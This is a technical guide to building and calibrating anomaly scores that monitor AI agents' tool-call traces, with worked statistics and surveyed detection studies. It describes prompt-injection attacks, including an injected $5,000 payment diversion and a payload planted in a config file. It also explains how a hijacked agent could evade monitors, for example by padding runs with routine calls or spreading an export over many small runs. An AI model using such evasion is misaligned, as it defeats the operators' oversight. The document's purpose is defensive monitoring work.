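# Behavioural deviation scores for AI agents: building, calibrating and maintaining them

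## What a behavioural deviation score is

A behavioural deviation score is a number that measures how far one piece of work by an AI agent departs from the way that agent normally works. A monitoring system counts things the agent did, compares each count with the agent's own history, combines the comparisons into a single score and alerts a person if the score is high enough. The method comes from computer security, where researchers began to profile human users this way in the 1980s. It still relies on their assumption that an attacker or a fault will make behaviour look unusual. But an agent can do damage in steps that look routine, and it can also do something harmless for the first time, so a high score is a reason to inspect what happened, not proof that something went wrong.

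### Terms and a worked example

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as searches, database queries or code execution, over several steps. A run is the agent's work on one task, from request to finish. During a run, the surrounding software records a trace, which lists the tools the agent called, in order, with their arguments and results. Traces are long and mostly text, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. The monitoring system therefore reduces each trace to a few features, which are quantities a program can compute from the trace, such as the number of tool calls.

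In a hypothetical example, an agent reads a support ticket, looks up the relevant records and drafts a reply. Its operators have traces of 300 past runs that they consider normal. For each of four features, they calculate the mean and standard deviation over those runs, and these statistics form the agent's baseline. The standard deviation measures how widely the runs scatter around the mean. If the mean is 6 tool calls and the standard deviation is 2, a run with 5 or 8 calls is unremarkable.

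The operators measure data volume as the base-10 logarithm of the number of records returned, so 10 records count as 1, 100 as 2 and 1,000 as 3. The baseline mean of 1.5 corresponds to about 32 records, and values within one standard deviation of it correspond to roughly 13 to 79 records.

Now the agent finishes a new run, run A, with 10 tool calls, 3,000 records returned, 3 distinct tools and 9,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text). For each feature the system computes a z-score, which is the observed value minus the baseline mean, divided by the baseline standard deviation:

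| Feature (invented figures) | Baseline mean | Standard deviation | Run A | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 | 2 | 10 | (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 |
| Records returned, log10 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.477 | (3.477 − 1.5) / 0.4 = 4.94 |
| Distinct tools | 3 | 1 | 3 | (3 − 3) / 1 = 0 |
| Tokens | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | (9,000 − 8,000) / 2,000 = 0.5 |

The division puts features with different units on one scale. Run A used 1,000 more tokens than the mean and made only 4 more calls, but its call count is the larger deviation because this agent's token use usually varies by thousands and its call count by a couple.

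Almost all of run A's deviation comes from one feature, the number of records the agent pulled, which was about 95 times its typical value. The agent used its usual number of tools and close to its usual amount of text. The four z-scores are consistent with both an alarming explanation (a customer's message contained hidden instructions to export the customer table) and a mundane one (a manager asked for every ticket about one product).

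To decide whether a run should raise an alert, the system combines the deviations of all its features into one number, the anomaly score. The method of combination matters a good deal for a run like A, with one extreme value and three modest ones. The threshold is the anomaly score above which a run raises an alert. Operators judge a threshold by its false-positive rate, which is the share of normal runs that raise an alert, and its detection rate, which is the share of runs of a stated abnormal kind that do. A detection rate should specify the kind because a score that catches most bulk exports of data may catch none of the runs in which an agent quietly changes one customer's bank details, and a single overall rate would hide that.

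### Neighbouring checks

A deviation score differs from other ways of overseeing an agent. A fixed permission rule determines in advance whether the agent may take an action, while a deviation score compares the actions it took with its history. A language model can read the content of traces and judge whether something looks wrong, while a deviation score is calculated from a few quantities. Grading an agent's answers measures whether the work is correct, but the ticket agent could send a good reply after reading 3,000 records it didn't need.

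The argument for adding a score to permission rules is that an agent can misbehave without exceeding its permissions. In *Bringing agents into the picture*, Hunt describes an agent that normally reads a few internal documents and writes summaries for one team. If it suddenly retrieves far more data, opens unfamiliar repositories or works at odd hours, it may still be authorised to do all of this, so its permissions give a security team almost no help in deciding whether to worry. Hunt has a commercial interest in this argument, as chief product officer of Securonix, which sells behavioural monitoring. But the argument doesn't depend on the product, and he grants that such a change may have a reasonable explanation.

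### From intrusion detection to agents

In 1980 James P. Anderson wrote, in a technical report for a classified customer, that audit records (logs of who did what on a computer) could expose misuse. The textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* lists that report in its timeline of intrusion detection, followed by a 1985 US Navy grant to the research institute SRI for a prototype called the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES). Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* came out in 1986, though researchers commonly cite the 1987 version. Denning worked out how to compare behaviour with a profile and offered several ways to implement the comparison, and the chapter describes her paper as the field's seminal work.

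SRI later rebuilt IDES as NIDES, the "next-generation" system. *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Debra Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) explains why the system monitors behaviour. Attackers get past passwords and insiders abuse their legitimate access, but somebody on a stolen account will probably not use it the way its owner does. Two early studies tested this idea. One, at SRI, analysed accounting data from IBM mainframes and produced an algorithm that could tell users apart by their behaviour profiles. The other, led by Teresa Lunt at the company Sytek, studied audit trails for security. Together, they gave the first experimental evidence that people have recognisable patterns of computer use and that simulated intrusions differ from normal use. Anyone scoring an agent needs the same kind of evidence about that agent, because a baseline won't help if its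 normal runs differ from one another as much as they differ from bad ones.

NIDES used statistics to score how unusual a user's activity was, and it also ran a set of expert-system rules. According to Anderson and colleagues, rules are more efficient at catching the exploitation of known weaknesses, while statistics can detect intrusions that exploit unknown ones. This division still seems right for agents. If the operators of the ticket agent know that it must never email a customer list, they should write a rule against it rather than wait for an anomaly score to rise.

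SRI also tried the method on software in a side project called Safeguard, which profiled applications instead of people to catch programs disguised as approved ones. The NIDES statistics flagged simulated impostors 101 times in 130 opportunities, a detection rate of 78 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 1.3 per cent. This is a good early example of reporting both rates together and stating what kind of abnormal behaviour was tested. The results are a weak guide to how well the method would work on agents, because the impostors were either unusually resource-hungry programs or ordinary programs that SRI tested against another program's profile, and neither kind chose its steps afresh for each task the way a language model does.

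The commercial descendant of this work is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), a term the research firm Gartner coined in 2015. Companies use it to profile employees from logs of activity such as sign-ins and file access. The "entity" in the name refers to devices, applications and servers, which are also profiled, so adding agents was a small change. The security company Exabeam did this in September 2025, through an integration with what is now Google Gemini Enterprise, and expanded the product in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* (2026). Exabeam says it was the first to apply UEBA to agents. Google has a similar feature, Agent Anomaly Detection.

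Behavioural profiles designed for people need to be adapted for agents. Exabeam's field chief information security officer, in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, points out that human analytics rely on stable habits, such as office hours, familiar locations and the same few applications. Activity at 3 am may be worth checking for an employee but is normal for an agent, which may also access dozens of services within seconds as part of one legitimate job. Some of the most useful signals about people are therefore much less informative about agents, and high volume alone is a weak signal.

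### The position in late 2026

Agent monitoring has no agreed standard. The nearest thing is a proposal: Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, sets out a framework that would do for agents what UEBA does for users. Raza Sharif works at CyberSecAI Ltd, and the document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that an author posts with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. The first version, of 15 April 2026, was due to expire on 17 October. Sharif renewed it on 26 August, and version 01 runs until 27 February 2027. Renewal keeps a draft alive without giving it any standing. The IETF's own listing showed no working stream and no consensus behind the April version, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as "work in progress". (Securonix uses the same four letters for "Agent and Entity Behaviour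 Analytics", which is a product idea and has nothing to do with the draft.)

Sharif's design scores single events, such as a tool call or a payment, whereas the ticket agent's operators score whole runs. The software that hosts the agent signs a record of each event and links it to the previous record, so a deleted record leaves a visible gap. An analyser keeps two baselines, one over a rolling 24 hours and one over 90 days, and measures deviation from both. The longer baseline is meant to expose an attacker who gradually shifts the agent's behaviour until something harmful looks normal. A minimal baseline covers the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of distinct tools per unit of time, the cost per task, how concentrated payments are among recipients and, where it applies, the agent's operating hours.

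From these the analyser computes a score between 0 and 1 with four parts: the event rate, the mix of event types, how likely the chosen tool was under the baseline, and agreement with a peer group, meaning a set of agents whose histories are pooled into a shared baseline. Sharif lets implementers choose the weights but requires them to disclose their choice to the people who receive the alerts. Two companies could both follow the draft and give the same event quite different scores. A score of 1 stands for the largest deviation seen during the baseline period, so an event that deviates ten times as much can score no higher than one that matches that maximum.

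An appendix to the draft describes an example attack. An online shop's agent normally produces about 8 events a minute and pays through one provider 95 per cent of the time, in amounts around $40. An attacker slips instructions into text the agent reads (a prompt injection), and for half a minute the agent repeatedly tries to send $5,000 to a new recipient through a rarely used provider. The event rate rises to 30 a minute, payments rise from 40 per cent of events to all of them, and the analyser recommends suspending the agent. The figures are assumptions, and the April version reports no trial on real or simulated agents. The attack is also about as obvious as an attack can be. Sharif concedes that the framework cannot detect a malicious agent that always stays within its baseline.

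In another individual draft, dated July 2026, Pei defines a common format for traces and for records of anomaly signals, but leaves detection algorithms out of scope. The two drafts would let companies exchange data about deviations, but neither settles how to compute a good score.

Evidence on how security teams are coping comes mostly from companies that sell to them. In November 2026 Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. It had launched a governance product in July that sets a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats*, 2026), and in September it announced another that monitors agents for unexpected activity (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into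 one suite*, 2026). The company therefore has a direct commercial interest in finding that teams cannot tell what is normal for their agents.

NewsBreak's *New Research from Abnormal AI Finds Nearly Half of Security Teams Say* relays the press release's finding that 46 per cent of respondents called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for agents. Agents also topped the list of planned investments in behavioural monitoring, at 43 per cent against 14 per cent for API integrations (connections between programs). IT Brew reports that 43.6 per cent had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, apparently in answer to a different question.

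Other answers from the survey don't fit easily with the headline. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five respondents rated themselves very or extremely effective at the same task, which leaves hardly anyone in the middle. About 72 per cent thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, yet only around half kept baselines for agents, against 76.2 per cent for user sign-ins. The mismatch may be partly because "non-human identities" include service accounts that run the same backup every night, which are much easier to predict than an agent. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but the survey supports fairly well the claim that practice is uneven.

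Just over half of the survey's respondents said that an anomaly typically took at least four hours from detection to the end of the investigation and repair. False positives can therefore take up a lot of time, and respondents named them among the main obstacles to wider use. Help Net Security adds that a record of an agent opening a file doesn't show whether the agent had a reason to open it, which can only be determined from its assignment. Patricia Titus, Abnormal's field chief information security officer, told IT Brew that companies struggle to define normal behaviour because they lack a proper inventory of their agents. She advised them to give each agent an owner who would establish a baseline for it.

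An agent's owner still needs its traces, and many companies seem not to have them. Salt Security, another vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals in 2026. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that only 12.5 per cent said they could consistently follow an agent's complete path from the first instruction through its tools to the outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the day before. A company in that position cannot yet reliably compute even the ticket agent's four simple features.

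## Choosing which behaviour to measure

A company that keeps full traces still has to decide how much of an agent's work to score at a time and which quantities to compute from it. Both decisions limit what the score can detect, because no threshold can catch misbehaviour that leaves those quantities unchanged.

### A call, a window or a whole run

The smallest unit is a single tool call. A monitoring system can score a call after it returns and before the agent takes its next step, and a lookup that returns 3,000 records stands out. But if the ticket agent makes 100 lookups of 10 records each, each one looks ordinary. Scoring calls individually also ignores their order. Sharif's draft, which scores single events, deals with this by separately checking sequences of events against detection rules, but these rules catch only patterns that somebody has already written down.

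A window covers, say, the last 20 calls or the last five minutes. Windows suit bursts of activity because the alert can come while the burst is under way. An attacker who works slowly enough does not trigger an alert. If the agent handles several tickets at once, a window mixes their calls unless the trace labels each call with the identifier of its run.

The ticket agent's operators score whole runs. Each run is one task, so they can compare similar runs and use totals as well as the order of calls. However, they get the score only after the run ends, when the data may already be gone. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tests a detector that classifies a session only after its last call, and considers it suitable for audits and investigations rather than for blocking. In a long run, one bad call can also be hard to detect among hundreds of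 good ones, and an agent that works for weeks without finishing gets no score in that time.

Operators can shorten the delay by recomputing the features after each call. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that does this with eight features and no extra calls to a language model. Operators must then compare each unfinished run with past runs at the same point, because any unfinished run looks small next to finished ones.

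Some changes are too slow to show in any single run, so detecting them requires comparing groups of runs. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* gives two examples: a gradual rise in the share of cases the agent escalates, and a drift towards less capable tools.

### Volume and rate

Most of the ticket agent's features are counts. Other features of this type are failed calls, retries, calls per minute and the size of the largest single result. They take little compute, and the trace needs to record only tool names, times, sizes and token counts, so the operators don't have to store anything a customer wrote.

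Counts detect bulk exports and agents stuck in a loop, but they miss harmful actions that involve a normal number of calls and records, such as a change to one customer's bank details. They also depend on what the software logged. Run A had a z-score of 4.94 for records returned but only 2 for tool calls, so it would have looked mildly unusual in a trace that listed the calls without the size of their results.

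Another weakness of rates and durations is that they change when the model's provider is slow, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. AWS considers latency and error rates necessary but insufficient because, it says, subtle drift first appears in things like tool choice, escalation and output quality, though it offers no data for this.

### The mix of tools

Run A used three distinct tools, which equals the baseline mean, but that count doesn't measure how often it used each one. Tool names have no mean or standard deviation, so the operators compare each tool's share of calls instead.

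Over its 300 baseline runs the ticket agent made 1,800 calls. Suppose that 20 per cent of them read a ticket, 50 per cent looked up records and 30 per cent drafted a reply. In its latest 20 runs it made 120 calls: 18 reads, 84 lookups and 18 drafts, or 15, 70 and 15 per cent. (All the ticket agent's figures in this section are invented, like those before.) The chi-square statistic compares each observed count O with the count E that the old mix predicts:

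χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = (18 − 24)² / 24 + (84 − 60)² / 60 + (18 − 36)² / 36 = 1.5 + 9.6 + 9 = 20.1

A value above 13.8 would occur in about one window in a thousand if the calls were independent draws from the old mix. But one lookup tends to lead to another, so that probability can make the result look rarer than it is. A safer check is to compute the statistic for many past groups of 20 runs and count how often it reached 20.1.

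An alternative is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two mixes P and Q lie from their average M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tool in common. For the ticket agent, M is 17.5, 60 and 22.5 per cent. The two sums are 0.0315 and 0.0346, and the divergence is their average, 0.033.

Chi-square grows with the number of calls, while the divergence depends only on their proportions. Ten times as many calls in the same proportions would raise chi-square to 201 and leave the divergence at 0.033. That makes the divergence easier to compare across busy and quiet agents, but the divergence doesn't account for chance variation. An unremarkable six-call run with one read, two lookups and three drafts has a divergence of 0.031 from the baseline, nearly the same as the 120-call window, but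 it is much weaker evidence of a change in behaviour. The operators should therefore compute the divergence for past runs or windows of similar length and take the z-score of the new value against those.

A change in an agent's mix of tool calls can show that it has stopped drafting replies and does little but look things up, but not that it has started looking up different things. This limitation matters most for general-purpose tools. If an agent does everything through one tool that runs database commands, that tool always makes up 100 per cent of the mix, so the trace must record enough of the arguments for the extractor to distinguish reading from deleting.

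### The order of calls

A transition table lists how often each tool follows each other tool. To build one, the trace must preserve the sequence of calls within a run. The ticket agent's table might look like this:

| Previous call | Next: read ticket | Next: look up records | Next: draft reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Look up records | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Draft reply | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

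The surprisal of a step is −log₂ of its probability. A step with probability ½ carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/50 carries 5.6 bits. For a run with calls a₁ to aₙ, the mean surprisal is:

S = −[log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₂) + … + log₂ p(aₙ | aₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

In one run, the agent reads the ticket, looks up records three times and drafts a reply twice. The transitions between these actions carry 0.15, 0.74, 0.74, 1.40 and 0.15 bits, a mean of 0.63. In a second run, the agent reads the ticket, drafts a reply, looks up records three times and drafts again. These transitions carry 5.64, 4.32, 0.74, 0.74 and 1.40 bits, a mean of 2.57. If the baseline runs average 0.9 bits with a standard deviation of 0.4, the second run has a z-score of (2.57 − 0.9) / 0.4 = 4.2.

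The agent made the same six calls in both runs, so the number and mix of calls can't distinguish them. In the second run, it wrote an answer before looking anything up. It may have invented the answer, or the question may have been easy.

A step that never occurred in the baseline has probability zero and infinite surprisal. The usual fix is to add a small number to every cell before computing the probabilities. With 1 added to each of the three cells in a row, a step that never occurred in 300 opportunities gets a probability of 1/303 and a surprisal of 8.2 bits.

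Large tables are hard to estimate because most of their cells are nearly empty, and 20 tools already make 400 cells. Deng studied 347 traces that one production system generated over eight days, and grouped more than 20 tools into four kinds of action (explore, execute, plan and verify), which need only 16 cells. This grouping loses detail, because reading one customer's record and reading the whole customer table both count as exploring.

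Deng's figures also show that rare behaviour is not necessarily bad. Only 2.1 per cent of the steps that followed an execution were verifications, so a score built on this table would have penalised the agent for each one, at about 5.6 bits of surprisal. Yet the agent succeeded in all 20 runs in which it verified immediately after an execution, compared with 92.5 per cent of runs overall.

With enough calls, operators can compare whole transition tables by Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) applies a similar method to prose, using transitions between more and less predictable words instead of tools. It compares each text with both human-written and machine-written references, but an agent's operators usually have references only for normal behaviour.

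### TraceAegis: learning the structure of normal traces

A transition table covers only the previous step, so it can't represent a rule that approval must come at some point before payment. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns longer structures. Its data comes from a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs the inputs, outputs and order of the calls but not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

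TraceAegis first assigns each tool to a level based on where it appears in normal traces. It then cuts the traces into short units that run down the levels, and a language model summarises the conditions that go with each unit. For a clinic agent, a unit that ends in an orthopaedics referral goes with complaints such as knee or arm pain. For a new trace, the system checks whether each unit has occurred before and, if so, whether the unit's conditions hold. It then labels the trace normal or abnormal. Operators who want a numerical score could count the violations.

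Liu and colleagues tested the system on a clinic agent and a procurement agent. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar, malicious sequences. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for instance by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the detection rate was 96 per cent for the clinic agent and 93 per cent for the procurement agent. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rates, but their precision and accuracy figures fit a test on 300 normal traces per agent, which implies rates of about 3 and 7 per cent. Without the split into units, the clinic agent's implied false-positive rate rose to about 49 per cent. In the procurement test, the system caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar ones with broken logic.

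A separate exercise shows why the order of calls deserves its own feature. Testers at a technology company attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. They planted a payload in a configuration file, and the agent then wrote its report before verifying its findings. A check of single calls would have found nothing overtly malicious. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 crafted anomalies in the sequence of calls (94 per cent), but Liu and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the exercise.

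These agents all follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits the method. If two tools appear in both orders in the normal traces, TraceAegis puts them on the same level and treats them as interchangeable. Because the ticket agent occasionally goes back from drafting to looking up records, its order check would probably pass the run that drafted first. The transition table records that this order is rare, so it is the better choice for an agent whose workflow varies.

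### Whose data the agent touched

Suppose the ticket agent is working on one customer's complaint and changes another customer's bank details. The run has a normal number of calls in a normal order, but the mismatch between the customer who wrote in and the account the agent changed reveals the problem.

Useful features of this type include the number of different customers whose records the agent read and the share of those records that belong to the person who opened the ticket. For a yes-or-no feature, the deviation is the surprisal of the observed value. If 6 of the 300 baseline runs changed somebody else's account, a run that does so has a deviation of log₂(300 / 6) = 5.6 bits.

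Sharif suggests tracking how concentrated an agent's payments are with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all recipients. It is 1 if a single recipient gets everything and 0.25 if four share equally. But if an agent normally pays one supplier and an attacker diverts every payment to a new account, the index stays at 1. Operators should also record whether the agent has paid each recipient before.

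These features don't detect misuse of the right customer's data, and they wouldn't settle the question about run A. An export of the customer table and a manager's request for every ticket about one product both involve many customers, so the trace would need to show who asked to tell them apart.

The trace must also attach an owner to every record the agent reads or changes, which makes the trace itself sensitive. Sharif's draft recommends hashed or tokenised identifiers (codes that stand in for the real ones) where these are enough to link events. They usually are, since the extractor only has to check whether two identifiers match. The hash needs a secret key. Without one, anyone could hash every possible customer number and find the one that matches.

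### The meaning of text

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To compute a deviation, the operators can average the vectors of the baseline runs into a vector c and measure the cosine distance of a new run's vector x from it:

d = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. Its z-score against the distances of past runs can be used like any other feature. If the agent handles both billing questions and password resets, the average may resemble neither, so the distance to the most similar past runs is a better choice.

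Zavrak's experiment suggests that the text of tool arguments and responses can be very useful for detecting attacks. It used 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from a benchmark in which the attacker alters a tool's inputs, its outputs or, most often, both. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments reached 0.64. The same detector reached 0.89 when it used embeddings of the arguments and responses instead, and a simpler classifier reached 0.975 on the same embeddings.

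Those figures overstate what a deviation score could achieve. The detectors learned from labelled attacks, which a baseline of normal runs doesn't contain. The attacks mainly changed content, which helps explain why content exposed them. The normal sessions came from eight language models while the attacks all targeted one, so a detector might have learned partly to recognise that model's style.

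Embeddings miss small but important edits. Changing one digit of an account number may hardly move the vector. Zavrak also cuts each text to 512 characters, so an instruction further down a long web page would never reach the embedding model. The trace has to hold the text, or the software has to embed it immediately and store the vector.

### LumiMAS: operational features against text

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2026) compares the two approaches on multi-agent applications. Its operational detector uses 35 features, including durations, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions. Its semantic detector uses embeddings of what the language models wrote. Both are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress normal logs and reconstruct them. They reconstruct unfamiliar logs badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. The combined detector is a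 third autoencoder that works on the compressed output of the other two.

Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. They induced the attacks themselves and built two applications specifically to bring out hallucinations and biased answers. Each test used 100 normal and 100 failed runs, and the main results, with GPT-4o mini running the agents, were as follows:

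| Type of failure | Operational: detection / false positives | Semantic: detection / false positives | Combined: detection / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Instructions in the user's input (three attacks) | 83% / 40% | 86% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Instructions on a web page | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
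| Poisoned reference data | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |
| Average over the seven scenarios | 79% / 38% | 79% / 25% | 77% / 27% |

On average, the semantic features detected failures as well as the operational ones and raised far fewer false alarms. Combining the two did not improve that average. The combination helped with hallucination and bias, but with poisoned reference data it raised more alerts on normal runs than on bad ones. When Solomon and colleagues merged the raw features before training a single autoencoder, detection of poisoned data rose to 82 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 38 per cent. The false-positive rate for hallucination rose from 12 to 33 per cent.

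The type of attack explains much of the pattern. The web page lured agents into following links repeatedly, which shows in the counts. Poisoned data changes what the agents write but not their routine. Among the attacks through user input, the operational detector caught every run in which the attacker wasted the agents' resources, but only 58 per cent of those with a hidden backdoor instruction, both at a false-positive rate of 40 per cent.

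The ranking doesn't hold for every model either. When o3-mini ran the agents, operational features detected 76 per cent of bias cases, against 58 per cent for semantic features, and raised fewer false alarms. Operators should compare the feature types on traces from their own agent before choosing one.

None of these detectors is ready to alert people on its own. A false-positive rate of 27 per cent means more than one alert for every four normal runs. The rate may be higher in practice, because Solomon and colleagues chose the thresholds using sets in which half the runs were known failures, and most operators have no such set. Having a language model review each alert let them cut the false-positive rate by about 60 per cent, though it slightly reduced detection.

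### Features that mislead

The most common mistake is choosing a feature that mostly measures task size. A complicated ticket needs more calls, records and tokens, so a score that adds them up will flag hard tasks. Deng found that failed runs clustered at short and medium lengths, so length alone is a poor sign of trouble. Features can also reflect the type of task. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in training and testing, the detector without text features seemed to reach 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools went with which task.

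Ratios remove some of the effect of size. Run A returned 300 records per call, against roughly 5 in a typical run, so its high record count isn't just due to making more calls. But a ratio stays normal when both of its quantities grow in proportion, so operators should also keep at least one plain total. If they have enough runs, they can also give each type of ticket its own baseline.

Redundant features count the same thing several times. Of the 35 operational features in LumiMAS, nine are averages, maxima and totals of input tokens, output tokens and their sum. An autoencoder may handle this redundancy, but a simple sum of z-scores would count one long document nine times. Composite measures such as the proposed Agent Stability Index, which combines many aspects of drift into one figure, can have the same problem. Correlation between features can be corrected when the deviations are combined,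 but it is easier not to collect near-copies.

The frequencies of rare categories are hard to estimate. A tool that appeared in one of 300 runs might have a true rate of one in 100 or one in 1,000. Operators can group rare tools by what they do, as Deng did, provided they keep dangerous tools separate. A tool that deletes accounts shouldn't share a category with one that archives old tickets merely because both are rare.

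Features that are nearly always zero can produce misleadingly large z-scores. Suppose 297 of the ticket agent's baseline runs had no permission errors and three had one each. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a single error gets a z-score of about 10. That is twice the z-score of run A's record count, although one run in a hundred has such an error. Its surprisal of 6.6 bits is a more sensible figure. If no baseline run had an error, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined unless the operators set a minimum standard deviation. Rare behaviour also makes it hard to detect a drop. If an agent hardly ever verifies its work, a feature that tracks verification can't show that it has stopped.

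Some features are easy to manipulate. In Deng's system the language model labels its own planning steps, and LumiMAS counts how often the word "Error" appears in a model's output. A hijacked agent can change either without hindering its attack. It can also pad a run with routine actions. If the agent that drafted too early adds 20 routine lookups, its mean surprisal falls from 2.57 to 1.10 bits and the z-score from 4.2 to 0.5. However, the padding brings the run to 26 tool calls, which is a z-score of 10 for that feature, so a simple count of tool calls can catch padding that mean surprisal misses. The best features measure something the agent must do to cause the harm. For example, an agent can't copy 3,000 records without reading them, although it can spread the job over 100 runs of 30 records each.

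Finally, the extractor can change as well as the agent. Adding a weather tool to one LumiMAS application changed the agent's behaviour and raised the false-positive rate from 25 to 89 per cent, while rewording an agent's description raised it only to 27 per cent. Replacing the embedding model can make the deviations jump even if the agent does exactly what it did before. Zavrak uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as do Solomon and colleagues, and this model produces 384 numbers per text. If its replacement also produced 384, the software would run without an error but return meaningless distances.

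Operators should therefore store the version of every extractor with its baseline. They should also keep the old texts so that they can re-embed them before switching to a new embedding model. Extractors that rely on a language model's judgements need the same care. When Liu and colleagues ran TraceAegis with the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of DeepSeek-V3, the clinic agent's implied false-positive rate rose from about 3 to 36 per cent. Even a token count can change with the model, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The ticket agent's mean of 8,000 could therefore shift even if the text of its replies stayed the same.

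## Estimating the baseline

A mean and standard deviation, like those in the ticket agent's baseline, describe a feature well when its values scatter evenly around the middle and no extreme run distorts them. Agents' histories often don't meet these conditions, and even an unchanged agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

A language model usually picks each next token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the number of different answers was 24 per cent of the number of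 runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7 it was about 99 per cent for both. The study is small and has a single author, and it measures only wording, so a harmless paraphrase counts as a different answer.

When an agent repeats a task, its actions vary less than its wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 and their arguments 0.69, while fewer than 5 per cent of the final answers matched word for word. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures may have changed, but the ranking suggests that the tools an agent calls, and their order, will usually give a tighter baseline than its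 text.

Token counts vary a great deal between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems. The most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code ten times per task and found a typical ratio of 2.5. On one task, the ten runs used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

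The two typical ratios agree better than they seem to, because ten runs are more likely to include an extreme value than four. If the logarithms of the token counts follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the largest and smallest value is 2.06 standard deviations for four runs and 3.08 for ten. The standard deviation of log10 tokens is therefore about log10(2) / 2.06 = 0.15 in the four-run study and log10(2.5) / 3.08 = 0.13 in the ten-run study. On this rough estimate, a run that uses twice the usual number of tokens on an identical task has a z-score of only 2.1 to 2.3, so a coding agent's operators shouldn't expect to learn much from a doubling alone.

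Averages over many tasks are steadier. In *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, the share of correct answers varied by only 0.84 percentage points over six repeats of a 1,540-question test at temperature 0. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points over three repeats for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When a language model graded the same traces three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. If a feature depends on a language model's judgement, some of its spread therefore comes from the extractor.

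### Mean, median or rank

The usual baseline consists of the mean m and standard deviation s of n past values:

m = Σx / n,  s = √[Σ(x − m)² / (n − 1)]

The z-score has its usual interpretation only if the values are roughly normal, in which case about one run in 740 has a z-score above 3. One extreme value can also distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose an agent's past tool-call counts are 5, 6, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 6, 5 and 60. The mean is 11.3 and the standard deviation is 17.1, so the 60 has a z-score of (60 − 11.3) / 17.1 = 2.84, and an operator who looks for z-scores above 3 will miss it.

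No value in this history could have scored above 3, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to score it. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives the maximum score in a sample of n values as (n − 1) / √n. For ten values, that is 9 / √10 = 2.85, so a count of 6,000 would also have scored below 3.

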